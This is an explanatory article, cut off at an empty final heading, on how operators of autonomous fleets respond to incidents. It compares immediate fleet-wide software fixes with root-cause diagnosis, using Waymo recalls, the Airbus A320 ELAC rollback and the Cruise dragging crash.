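# Responding when one autonomous machine misbehaves: fleet-wide software fixes and root-cause diagnosis

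## Background: shared software, incidents and the steps of a response

An autonomous machine carries out a task without a person controlling it from moment to moment. Examples include robotaxis, delivery robots, drones, and AI agents, programs that use an AI model to take actions on a computer on someone's behalf. A company usually runs a *fleet*, meaning all the machines with the same software or model under one operator or maker. Each vehicle, aircraft, robot or running copy of an agent in the fleet is a *unit*. An *incident* is an event in which a unit does something it should not have done, whether or not harm follows.

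After an incident, the operator has to deal with the unit involved and then decide what to do about the others, which may be about to do the same thing. It can change the software on every unit immediately, or first find out why the unit acted as it did. In the meantime, it can keep all or part of the fleet out of service. Operators often do some of each, so the dispute is mostly about the order of these steps and how much an operator needs to know before changing software that thousands of machines share.

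Much of the public record on this comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. US law requires vehicle makers to file dated reports on safety defects with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo staff, described the company as the only one then running cars without a human driver at scale in the United States. The number of Waymo reports is therefore not evidence that its vehicles perform worse than other companies' vehicles.

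### What units share and where they differ

Robotaxis that run the same software are likely to misread the same situations, whereas one taxi driver's mistake doesn't make other drivers more likely to repeat it. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, several minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software could wrongly predict how a vehicle towed in that way would move. Makers use Part 573 reports to notify NHTSA of defects, and state in them what percentage of the listed equipment has the defect. The figure might be a few per cent for a batch of badly cast brake parts, but Waymo reported 100 per cent for the 444 vehicles listed, two of which had hit the truck.

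Units share learned parameters as well as code written by programmers. These parameters are the numbers inside a neural network, which training sets. Robotaxis also share maps, procedures and the people who carry out those procedures. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes remote assistance, in which staff at a distance can confirm what a vehicle's sensors show or direct it to pull over, but cannot drive it. Waymo later told California's Public Utilities Commission that during a power outage in the state, requests for this help ran far above the usual volume, answers came late, and some cars stood waiting at intersections with dark traffic signals. This could have happened even if every car was working properly, because they all depended on the same pool of staff.

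Other things vary from unit to unit. One car has a dirty sensor or a worn brake, another works in a rainier city, and no two encounter the same traffic. Copies of an AI agent have hardly any hardware of their own to wear out, but they differ in the instructions, files, tools and permissions that users give them. An incident in one unit is therefore evidence about the whole fleet, but the strength of that evidence is uncertain. The other units are probably fine if a loose cable caused the incident, but a fault in something shared is present in every unit, including those that have not yet encountered the situation that triggers it.

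### The steps of a response

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act through physical bodies, lists five steps after an incident, in order: stabilise the situation and protect people, preserve the evidence, identify the technical and organisational causes, correct the system or the procedure, and validate the correction before the machine returns to service. Somebody must first notice the incident, and in regulated industries somebody must also report it, which makes seven steps. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which refers to the technical specification ISO/TS 5083:2025, similarly divides the period after deployment into monitoring, incident handling, change management and field updates.

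*Detection* at Waymo uses vehicle monitoring and concerns raised by employees, riders, suppliers and the public. Collisions are only a small part of what is worth detecting. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also counts near misses, unexpected stops, repeated retries and human corrections, and warns that an absence of recorded harm may come from limited use, incomplete reporting or chance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), which follows a United Nations assessment method, says in-service monitoring aims to show early when a vehicle responds differently from the system that passed its approval tests. This monitoring continues after software updates because an update can introduce a new fault, called a *regression*.

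*Containment* means stopping the harm from continuing or recurring while the cause is still unknown. Webb and colleagues describe engineers on call at all hours who can take all or part of the fleet out of operation.

*Preservation of data* comes next, because installing new software on the unit replaces the software that investigators want to examine. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a useful log identifies the software and model versions, the hardware configuration, the task, the relevant observations, the actions the system proposed and those it executed, any human intervention, and the timing of these events. Waymo makes the software and owns its driverless vehicles, so it is the first to hold the records.

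*Diagnosis* is the search for the reason a machine misbehaved. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) separates testing, which identifies a fault, from debugging, which locates and repairs it. A video of a car driving past a stopped school bus is enough to identify a fault but does little to help locate it. At Waymo, engineers do this work. Favarò and colleagues say that the company ranks software bugs partly by the worst harm each could plausibly cause, even if the event that revealed the bug was minor.

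*Correction* changes the software, the map or the procedure, and *verification* checks that the change works. Engineers test the new version before release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) commits the company to the same analysis for a safety-relevant update as for its first driverless service. After release, the operator has to check that the behaviour has stopped on the road, and the regulator may check again. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether an earlier Waymo fix for passing school buses had worked.

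*Reporting* is the company's duty towards regulators, each with deadlines of its own. It often starts well before the other steps are over.

### Two levels of decision at Waymo

Two bodies inside Waymo make most of the decisions that its filings record. The Field Safety Committee handles problems that arise in operation. Webb and colleagues describe a committee in this role that has members from the safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams, sends incoming information to the right staff for analysis, and decides whether to act. The Safety Board, which consists of executives from safety, engineering and product, ranks above the Field Safety Committee.

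Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows this division of labour in a case where cars stopped for school buses and then drove on too soon. Engineers identified the behaviour in October 2025 and wrote a software change. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee decided to release it ahead of the normal schedule and began analysing the risk the behaviour posed. Waymo installed the change in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December the Safety Board reviewed the risk, including figures on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall.

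The committee chose the software the cars would run, while the board decided whether the company would declare a safety defect. The board does not always reach a decision at its first meeting. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it reviewed a problem with freeway construction zones on 1 June 2026, asked for more information and decided a week later. By then the committee had taken the cars off freeways.

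The Safety Board also approves new software releases, on the recommendation of a separate steering committee. Favarò and colleagues note that a single event has been enough to block a release or restrict a service already running.

### The instruments

A *fleet-wide fix* is a software change that the operator installs on every affected unit, usually over the air (by wireless download). Several narrower terms for such changes overlap because each is defined by a different feature of the change.

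A *hotfix* is a fix released outside the normal software schedule. It can change anything from one line of code to a whole neural network. In a *staged release*, the operator installs the change on a few units first and on more as results come in, so that it can catch a regression while few machines are affected. Hotfixes can also be released in stages, as the school-bus hotfix was.

A *rollback* returns the fleet to an earlier version, which has the advantage of a record on the road. It also brings back any faults the newer version had fixed, and it does not help if the earlier version has the same defect. Waymo reported that the school-bus behaviour first appeared in an August 2025 release, so an earlier version presumably did not have it. The construction-zone recall covers systems going back to March 2022, which suggests that there was no version without the defect to return to.

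*Retraining* means running the training process again, with new or differently weighted examples, to change the learned parameters. Programmers can identify the line of code they edited, but retraining may shift many parameters at once and so change the machine's behaviour in situations that nobody meant to alter.

A *configuration or map change* alters the settings or the map that the software uses, but not the program itself. After a car hit a utility pole in an alley in 2024, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) listed two remedies: a software update to improve the response to poles, and a map update that added a hard road edge between such poles and the drivable surface.

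An *operating restriction* limits where, when or whether units may run, without changing how they make decisions. It can use the same technical means as a correction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that after one of its cars drove into a flooded road in April 2026, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from roads at risk. These measures did not make the cars better at judging floodwater. Regulators can also impose restrictions. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then halted freeway driving across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Grounding*, the most extreme restriction, halts the whole fleet or every unit of one type. It can be brief. For example, Waymo suspended its ride service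 on the evening of the power outage and resumed it in most areas the next day.

### Recalls, and why they often come last

In US vehicle law, a *recall* is the formal notice and remedy of a safety defect. The remedy may be only a software update, so the cars need not return to a garage. NHTSA (2021) told Tesla in a letter that a maker must notify the agency when it determines that its vehicles have a safety defect. This duty still applies when the maker sends the fix over the air, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021) reported from the same letter. A recall also brings obligations that a hotfix alone does not. For example, when NHTSA acknowledged the construction-zone recall, it asked for eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones.

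The notice does not have to come before the repair. Waymo (2024) wrote that its first towed-truck recall concerned "the software present on our fleet at the time of the two collisions", which the company had by then replaced. The gap between repair and notice was longest for collisions with gates and chains, where Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions continuing talks with NHTSA about how to compare the risk.

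| What the vehicles did | Change complete on all affected vehicles | Safety Board decides on recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a towed truck (24E-013) | 12 January 2024 | 7 February 2024 |
| Hit a utility pole (24E-049) | 6 June 2024 | 5 June 2024 |
| Hit gates and chains (25E-034) | 26 December 2024 | 1 May 2025 |
| Passed stopped school buses (25E084) | 17 November 2025 | 2 December 2025 |
| Entered a flooded road (26E026) | 20 April 2026, restriction only | 24 April 2026 |
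| Entered freeway construction zones (26E035) | 29 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 |

(The towed-truck report gives the year of the board's decision as 2023, evidently an error.) The date of a recall does not reliably show how long a fleet ran with a fault. In the flood case, the recall came before any final fix existed, and NHTSA (2026) asked Waymo to describe one later in an amended report. In the school-bus case, all 3,067 vehicles had been running the new software for more than three weeks when Waymo filed the recall on 10 December 2025.

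### Trigger, root cause and contributing factor

Suppose a delivery robot on a wet pavement steers round a parked bicycle, puts a wheel over the kerb and topples into the road. The bicycle is the *trigger*, the event that set off this incident at this moment. Investigators then discover that the maker trained the robot's edge detector almost entirely on pictures of dry pavement, and that the detector misses wet kerbs. This is the *root cause*, the condition whose removal would have prevented this incident and would prevent others like it. They also find mud on the robot's camera and a speed setting that left little time to brake. These are *contributing factors*, which made the fall more likely or worse but would not have caused it on their own.

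If the operator only moves the bicycle, another robot will fall beside the next dustbin. Lowering the speed setting across the fleet would make the falls rarer and milder, and retraining the detector on wet kerbs should end them. But a bystander's video of the fall would look the same if the detector handled wet kerbs well and had missed this one because of the mud. In that case, new software for the fleet would achieve nothing, and the operator would instead need to wipe off the mud and set a cleaning schedule.

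In real incidents, the root cause can be hard to single out. For the utility pole, Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold for a collision to occur, including a gap in the map and a low score from the perception system for the damage a collision would do. Any of the four could be called the root cause, and one could also go further back and ask why nobody had tested for the combination. The Part 573 form has a separate box for the cause of a defect, but Waymo left it empty or marked it "not reported" in the reports on the towed truck, the pole, the school buses, the flood and the construction zones, though its description of the school-bus defect does explain how the behaviour came about.

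### Why aviation belongs in the comparison

Airliners are automated rather than autonomous, because pilots remain in charge of the flight. An autopilot holds the course and height that the crew selects, and flight-control computers move the aircraft's control surfaces in response to the pilots' inputs. Yet aircraft of one type share a design and often software, and aviation has the oldest practice of acting on a whole fleet after one event. Its regulators can ground a type, or order every operator to inspect or modify it by a set date. Aviation also has the longest experience with orders issued before anyone understood the cause.

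### Four positions

The arguments over what to do after an incident come down to four positions:

- Change the software of the whole fleet at once, because every unit shares the fault and can repeat it for as long as the operator waits.
- Find the cause before changing the software, because a change that rests on a guess may miss the fault or add a new one.
- Restrict operation first, because a restriction protects people now and gives engineers time to find the cause.
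- Stop looking for a single root cause, because incidents come from several conditions acting together, and an inquiry that settles on one will leave the rest in place.

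## The case for changing the software of the whole fleet at once

The argument for an immediate fleet-wide fix has five steps:

1. All the units run the same software.
2. The fault that appeared in one unit is therefore probably present in all of them.
3. The fleet works every day, so the chance of a repeat grows for as long as engineers investigate.
4. A fix can reach every unit within days.
5. Waiting for a diagnosis therefore does more harm than acting without one.

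The case for updating the whole fleet depends mostly on the claim that the fault is probably in every unit. If that is wrong, the new software fixes nothing, and the operator has risked a regression on thousands of machines because of a problem in one.

### Whether the fault is in every unit

Aviation regulators routinely act on this claim. *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), an order from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), followed an event on a single aeroplane. The FAA issued it after finding that the unsafe condition is "likely to exist or develop on other products of the same type design". Under this standard, the FAA does not have to prove that the other aircraft have the fault.

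Many causes would make the claim false. A stone may have cracked the cover of one car's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). A technician may have refitted a camera slightly crooked, so that the car misjudges where objects are. Somebody may have tampered with the machine. Or the machine may have done what a person told it to do, for example if a remote assistant confirmed that the road was clear or a user told an AI agent to delete the wrong folder.

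Tampering and human instructions can exploit a weakness that every unit has. If text hidden in a web page can hijack one copy of an agent, it can probably hijack the others. And if the remote assistant was following the company's written guidance, other assistants who follow it will give other cars the same answer.

One way to separate these causes from shared ones is to replay the log of sensor data through the same software version on another unit or a laboratory computer. If the second machine makes the same mistake, the first machine's computer was probably not to blame. The sensors could still be at fault, because the log includes any bad images from a crooked camera, and those will mislead the second machine too. To rule that out, engineers have to compare the log with what a healthy unit senses in the same place. Replay can also miss a shared fault. If the cause was something the log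 did not capture, such as a momentary error in the computer's memory, the second machine won't repeat the mistake.

The other main check is to search the fleet's records for similar events. If ten other cars did the same thing, it is unlikely that they all had cracked lidar covers. Investigators also need to count how often the cars met the situation, since five failures in five encounters point to a very different fault than five in fifty thousand.

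NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a list of questions to Waymo about its cars and stopped school buses, covers much of this ground. NHTSA asked for:

- every similar incident of the previous three years, with the exact software and hardware version of the car
- whether the car was in a degraded state at the time
- when the car asked for remote assistance, and video of any help it received
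- how many times each vehicle in the fleet had encountered a stopped school bus
- every relevant design change since March 2020, with the versions before and after it.

If the incidents cluster in degraded cars, the cause is probably in those cars. The software release is the more likely cause if the incidents begin with it and appear in cars of every age and condition. Waymo later dated the school-bus behaviour to an August 2025 release.

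A fault that stays with one machine looks different. A US National Transportation Safety Board report on an Airbus A320 that turned back to Detroit in March 1996 describes erratic pitch control on two successive flights of the same aircraft, and maintenance messages that pointed to one flight-control computer or to the wiring from a sensor on the elevator (the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose). Changing the software of every A320 would not be a sensible first response to such a fault.

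A fault in one machine can expose a software flaw shared by the whole fleet. On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian centre for solar research, quotes the Australian investigators' conclusion that one of the aircraft's three air-data units had begun to send out false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart caused the flight-control computers to treat the aircraft as stalling and push the nose down. The flight-control software of every A330 and A340 had the limitation that let the spikes through. Replacing the air-data unit would have fixed the Qantas aircraft but left the rest of the fleet vulnerable to the same failure in another unit. Airbus redesigned the software that processed the readings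 and also modified the hardware.

So it is useful to ask whether the other units have a weakness that some trigger could expose. The trigger may be confined to one machine, such as a single failing part.

### What one video implied about Waymo's fleet

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation on 17 October, describes a single event. On 22 September, in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report. It noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. The agency judged it highly likely, based on this mileage and its contacts with the company, that similar incidents had already happened.

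This was a reasonable inference. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would need 200 years to cover what the fleet covered in a week, and bystanders with cameras are present for very few of those miles. If one such event in ten ended up on video, to invent a figure, one video would suggest about ten events. In December NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reported that the Austin school district alone had documented 19. Some of those may have happened after NHTSA wrote, but one badly calibrated car is unlikely to have caused all 19.

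High mileage makes a search of the fleet's records more informative. If the fault is in every unit and the situation that triggers it is common, millions of miles should contain other examples, and finding none would be evidence against a shared cause. High mileage alone does not show that a cause is shared, because it makes every kind of event more likely to have happened somewhere, including those caused by a cracked sensor.

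The effect can be large. Suppose engineers begin undecided, giving a shared cause a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that a search would turn up a similar event nine times in ten if the cause is shared, and one time in ten, by coincidence, if it is not. A successful search then raises the probability to 0.9, and an empty one lowers it to 0.1. (These figures are invented too.)

Miles are also only a rough measure of exposure. Cars encounter stopped school buses mainly at certain hours on school days, so a fleet could drive many millions of miles in summer without a chance to make this mistake. This is presumably why NHTSA asked for the number of encounters.

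### Weighing a fix now against a diagnosis first

The comparison can be put as a simple rule. Fixing the fleet now, instead of waiting for a diagnosis, avoids about *p·s·λ·D* events, where

- *p* is the probability that the cause is shared
- *s* is the chance that the fix works, if the cause is shared
- *λ* is the number of events per day across the fleet, if the cause is shared
- *D* is the number of days that diagnosis would take.

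Against this, the fix may introduce a regression. The expected cost of that is *q·r·T* events, where

- *q* is the chance that the fix contains a regression
- *r* is the number of events per day that the regression would cause
- *T* is the number of days until the operator catches it.

The operator should fix now if *p·s·λ·D* is larger than *q·r·T*.

In an invented example, the fix has an even chance of working (*s* = 0.5), a shared fault would cause one event every five days (*λ* = 0.2), and diagnosis would take 30 days (*D* = 30). The fix also has a one-in-ten chance of introducing a regression (*q* = 0.1), which would cause one event a day (*r* = 1) for five days before the operator caught it (*T* = 5).

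| Probability that the cause is shared (*p*) | Events avoided by fixing now | Events added by a possible regression | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | Fix now |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Fix now |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Wait |

The two sides are equal when the probability of a shared cause is about 0.17. On these numbers, an operator should change the whole fleet's software at any higher probability, even if it thinks the cause is probably not shared. The five-step argument doesn't need a conclusion this strong.

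The conclusion is also fragile. If diagnosis took six days instead of 30, waiting would be slightly better even at *p* = 0.8, because the fix would avoid 0.48 events and add 0.5. If the operator took 30 days to notice the regression, the regression would add 3 events, and the fix would again be worse than waiting. The case for acting at once is therefore strongest for operators who diagnose slowly but monitor well. That combination is slightly odd, since fast diagnosis and good monitoring both depend on good records.

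The operator can also use the rule to decide how long to search the fleet's records before changing the software. At *p* = 0.5, fixing immediately gives a net gain of 1.0 event. If the operator instead searches for one day and changes the software only if it finds another example, it has a 50% chance of finding one. Finding one raises *p* to 0.9, and the fix then avoids 2.61 events over the remaining 29 days, or 2.11 after subtracting 0.5 for the change itself. If the operator finds nothing, it leaves the software alone. The average gain is about 1.06, slightly more than from fixing immediately. With a three-day search, the average gain falls to about 0.97, slightly less than from fixing immediately. In this example, a search is therefore worth a delay of up to about two days.

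The formula counts all events equally, but driving past children leaving a bus is worse than stopping for no reason, so a real calculation would weight events by the harm they could do. It also assumes that the fleet operates as usual during diagnosis, although an operator can reduce *λ* by restricting the fleet. The chance that a fix works is easy to overestimate. The NTSB is investigating cases in which Waymo cars passed school buses in Austin in January 2026, after the recall.

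In a staged release, a regression does less harm but may take longer to notice. A regression that would cause one event a day across the whole fleet causes one every ten days on average if a tenth of the fleet has the new software, and the first stage may end before anyone notices the regression.

### The A320 action of November 2025

The largest recent fleet-wide software change was in aviation. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark in smooth air and clear weather. Its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA, the autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants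 suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025).

JetBlue first treated the event as a fault in one aircraft. Each A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control the elevators on the tail and the ailerons on the wings. According to the airline's report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025), flight recorder data pointed to the second ELAC. Technicians replaced it, the system passed its test, and the airline found it fit for continued service. This was reasonable given the evidence at the time, because a failed component in the computer could have left much the same traces. But the ground test could not rule out a software weakness that only a rare event would expose.

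The NTSB opened an investigation on 31 October. Both computers went to their manufacturer, Thales, in Châtellerault, France, where NTSB investigators attended the examination. Airbus tested possible explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and hydraulic parts. According to SIDC, these tests ruled out every scenario except a *single event upset*, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and flips a bit from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0.

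On 28 November Airbus sent airlines an alert. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) located the vulnerability in one model of the computer, the ELAC B, running software version L104. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to go back to an earlier version, L103+, before the next flight. EASA's *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025), an emergency directive from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, made this compulsory the same day, and the FAA followed within hours. Airlines could still fly an unmodified aircraft to a maintenance base, but without passengers and for no more than three flights.

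Airbus estimated the work at three hours of labour per aircraft. On most aircraft with data-loading equipment, mechanics could upload L103+ to one computer, check the part number, and repeat the process on the other. But some computers could not accept an upload, and some aircraft lacked the equipment to send one. In either case, mechanics had to replace both computers with ones that already held L103+. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reported that the older aircraft were understood to be the ones that needed new hardware.

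The action was fast for its size. On 1 December, three days after the alert, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft were still waiting for the change. According to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, Frontier modified 144 aircraft over the weekend without cancelling any flights because of the work, while JetBlue still had 50 of its 150 affected aircraft on the ground on Sunday afternoon. The FAA estimated the labour at $255 per aircraft, or about $140,000 for the roughly 550 aircraft on the US register that might need the change, but had no figure for parts.

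The airlines first had to find out which aircraft shared the fault. NPR's *Airbus calls for 'immediate' software upgrade to A320 aircraft* (2025) put the A320 family at more than 9,000 aircraft, so many of them did not have L104 in an affected configuration. United at first said that none of its aircraft were affected but later found six. American first counted 340 and later revised the number to 209. ch-aviation pointed out that the type as a whole was never grounded, and A320s with other software kept flying, although FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* calls the action a mass grounding. An operator that doesn't know which version each unit runs has to choose between stopping too many units and missing some.

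The A320 case is good evidence that a fix can reach thousands of machines in days, even when mechanics have to visit each one. It is weaker evidence for acting without a diagnosis, because Airbus issued its order 29 days after the flight, once specialists had examined the computers and engineers had tested the alternatives on a simulator. Aircraft with L104 kept carrying passengers during those 29 days.

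### The dispute over solar radiation

Airbus had identified a suspected cause by 28 November, but outside experts soon questioned part of its explanation. Airbus (2025) told the public that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on, and its alert to airlines referred to solar flares. SIDC objected that no proton event, a burst of energetic particles from the Sun, was under way in late October. It considered a cosmic ray, a particle from far outside the solar system, the most plausible cause. Clive Dyer, a space weather specialist at the University of Surrey, gave Space.com a similar explanation. In *Struck by a cosmic ray* he called the day's solar radiation unremarkable and far below the level that could affect aircraft electronics.

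Two weeks after the JetBlue flight, on 11 and 12 November, a solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times the normal background, which SIDC describes as the highest level in almost 20 years. The aircraft in question still had L104. *A320 groundings* (2025), from the aviation newsletter Visual Approach, noted that there were no known reports of aircraft anomalies. This is evidence against the idea that these aircraft readily pitch down whenever radiation is high. L104 could still be at fault, because a particle would presumably have to hit a particular bit at a particular moment, and the storm was short.

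Another objection concerns the switchover from one ELAC to the other. The French notice, relaying preliminary information from the US authorities, says the pitch-down probably happened during one. Passengers have since sued, and AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that their complaint alleges JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot glitch across the fleet during such switchovers. This allegation does not necessarily conflict with the radiation account, since a corrupted computer might have caused the switchover.

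Software may make a computer more sensitive to radiation. Particles hit the chip at roughly the same rate whatever program it runs, but some programs may cope worse than others with a wrong value. Safety engineers discussed this on a mailing list in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), and one suggested that a condition tested in the new code could be more vulnerable to a flipped bit than anything in earlier versions.

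Whether a particle came from the Sun or from a distant star makes little difference to the decision to go back to L103+. The allegation that the fault lay in the switchover could matter much more, because if it is true and the older software had the same fault, airlines put thousands of aircraft back on a version with the same problem. Airbus stated in its alert that no earlier ELAC B software was affected.

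The investigators have been more cautious than Airbus. The NTSB's preliminary report, dated 29 January 2026 (AeroInside, *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*), mentions a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The investigation was still open in May 2026, according to the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2026). EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft and does not mention radiation either. More than seven months after the fleet-wide change, it still describes the computer's malfunction as only a possible contributing factor.

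### Why a rollback needs less diagnosis than new code

Airbus could act while much was still unexplained because it was returning to software that had already flown. Engineers can justify a rollback if they have good reason to think the older version doesn't have the fault, even if they don't know how the fault works. To write a correction, they have to know what the program should do differently, then check that the new version does it without causing worse problems.

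A rollback is more likely than new code to fix the fault and less likely to cause a regression. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the older version is 90 per cent likely to be free of the fault and has a 1 per cent chance of causing new trouble (*s* = 0.9, *q* = 0.01). With the other values as before, the rollback is worth doing if the probability of a shared cause is above about 1 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the new code earlier.

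Aircraft that went back to L103+ presumably lost some of the protection L104 had provided, and EASA's July directive required airlines to amend their flight manuals. Airbus's alert lists L104 as part of a programme called "Safety Beyond Standard", and a FlightGlobal report linked in the engineers' thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* describes the update as protection against loss of control in flight. One engineer on the list was struck that the developers had "got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". L104 was itself a fleet-wide improvement, and it apparently contained a regression that went unnoticed until one flight in October 2025.

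## The case for finding the cause before changing the software

Accident investigators and safety engineers can agree that a fault is probably in every unit and still object to changing the software straight away. An operator that doesn't know the cause can only change the behaviour that people saw, and such a fix has three likely problems:

- It leaves the source of the behaviour in place, so the same weakness can cause a different incident later.
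- It may move the fault elsewhere. Programmers usually had a reason for making the machine act as it did, and suppressing the behaviour can bring back the problem they were trying to solve.
- It removes the pressure to look further, because the complaints stop and the engineers return to other work.

The school-bus defect shows how solving one problem can create another. Waymo wrote in its recall report that it had designed its cars to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This design is usually helpful, but it apparently led cars to drive on while a school bus's red lights were still flashing. Engineers who knew only what the Atlanta video showed might have made the cars wait longer beside every stationary bus, and the cars would then have blocked buses again.

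### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

The best-documented case for diagnosis involves the crash of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The public version of Exponent's report is heavily redacted, so some details may be missing.

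A driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, and she ended up in front of the Cruise car, which then hit her too. The times below are counted from that second collision.

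| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The car begins to track the pedestrian | – |
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane | 13.5 |
| −4.8 | The car's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the system does not consider one | – |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −2.0 | The car stops tracking her continuously | – |
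| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The car issues braking and steering commands | 19.1 |
| 0 | The car hits her, and its software registers a side impact | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again and drags her about 20 feet | up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop | 0 |

The car moved off because its software responded to a side impact by pulling over, out of traffic. It could have gone as far as 100 feet. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's legs, and the software treated this as a fault in the car.

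### Securing the records and building one timeline

A diagnosis starts with the logs, which investigators need to secure before anyone updates or repairs the unit. The first recordings to arrive can be misleading. According to Dan Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car sent a three-second clip within moments of the crash and a 14-second clip followed at 9:32 p.m., but neither showed the car dragging the pedestrian. A 45-second video that did show it became available at 2:14 a.m., after the car was back at a Cruise facility, but no employee received a notification for more than four hours. Koopman found no mention of a methodical effort to preserve other evidence, such as the vehicle's configuration and the communication logs.

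Investigators then combine all the sources into one timeline. At Cruise, several people had pieces of it on the first night. Remote assistants in Arizona heard the bumps and saw the car already pulling over. Contractors who reached the scene at 10:17 p.m. found blood and skin on the road, which showed that the car had moved after the impact. Yet the communications team was drafting a statement that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. At 3:45 a.m., a Cruise manager using the remote-assistance data told colleagues that the car had driven on.

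An engineer who relied on the draft statement would have examined the braking but not the restart. A timeline also needs accurate clocks. Exponent's figures leave the time the Nissan stopped uncertain by about 0.6 seconds, which hardly matters. But the Cruise car was stationary for only a twentieth of a second, so a similar error in its own records could make the stop and the restart look like one movement.

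### The but-for test

With the timeline complete, investigators list the conditions that were present and ask of each one whether the incident would have happened without it. This is the *but-for test*. Quinn Emanuel applied it to the Nissan, and concluded that the accident would not have occurred if the Nissan's driver hadn't hit the pedestrian. Koopman calls this "narrowly true". Several conditions in the Cruise car also pass the test, and the answers differ for the first impact and the drag:

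| Condition | Would the car have hit her without it? | Would it have dragged her without it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Nissan hit her | No | No |
| The car did not brake as soon as she entered its lane | No | No |
| The system did not anticipate the Nissan's collision with her | Possibly not | Possibly not |
| The system registered a side impact | Yes | Probably not |
| The map did not show that the car was already in the outermost lane | Yes | Unclear |
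| The car moved off without waiting for remote assistance | Yes | Probably not |

Exponent found that the Cruise car would have missed the pedestrian if it had begun to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact. Cruise nevertheless wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent also considered that a reasonable human driver could not have reacted so fast. Whether the late braking counts as a fault therefore depends on whether the car is judged against a good human driver or against what the machine could have done.

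The Nissan's part in the crash passes the but-for test, but it is a poor candidate for the root cause. Cruise could not remove bad drivers from San Francisco, and the next incident might not involve one. Koopman points out that the woman could have seen the Nissan coming and run back across the Cruise car's path. Correcting the side-impact error would prevent similar dragging but not similar collisions. The choice of root cause therefore depends on which future incidents the operator wants to prevent, a point that critics of the idea of a root cause emphasize.

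### Changing one condition in simulation

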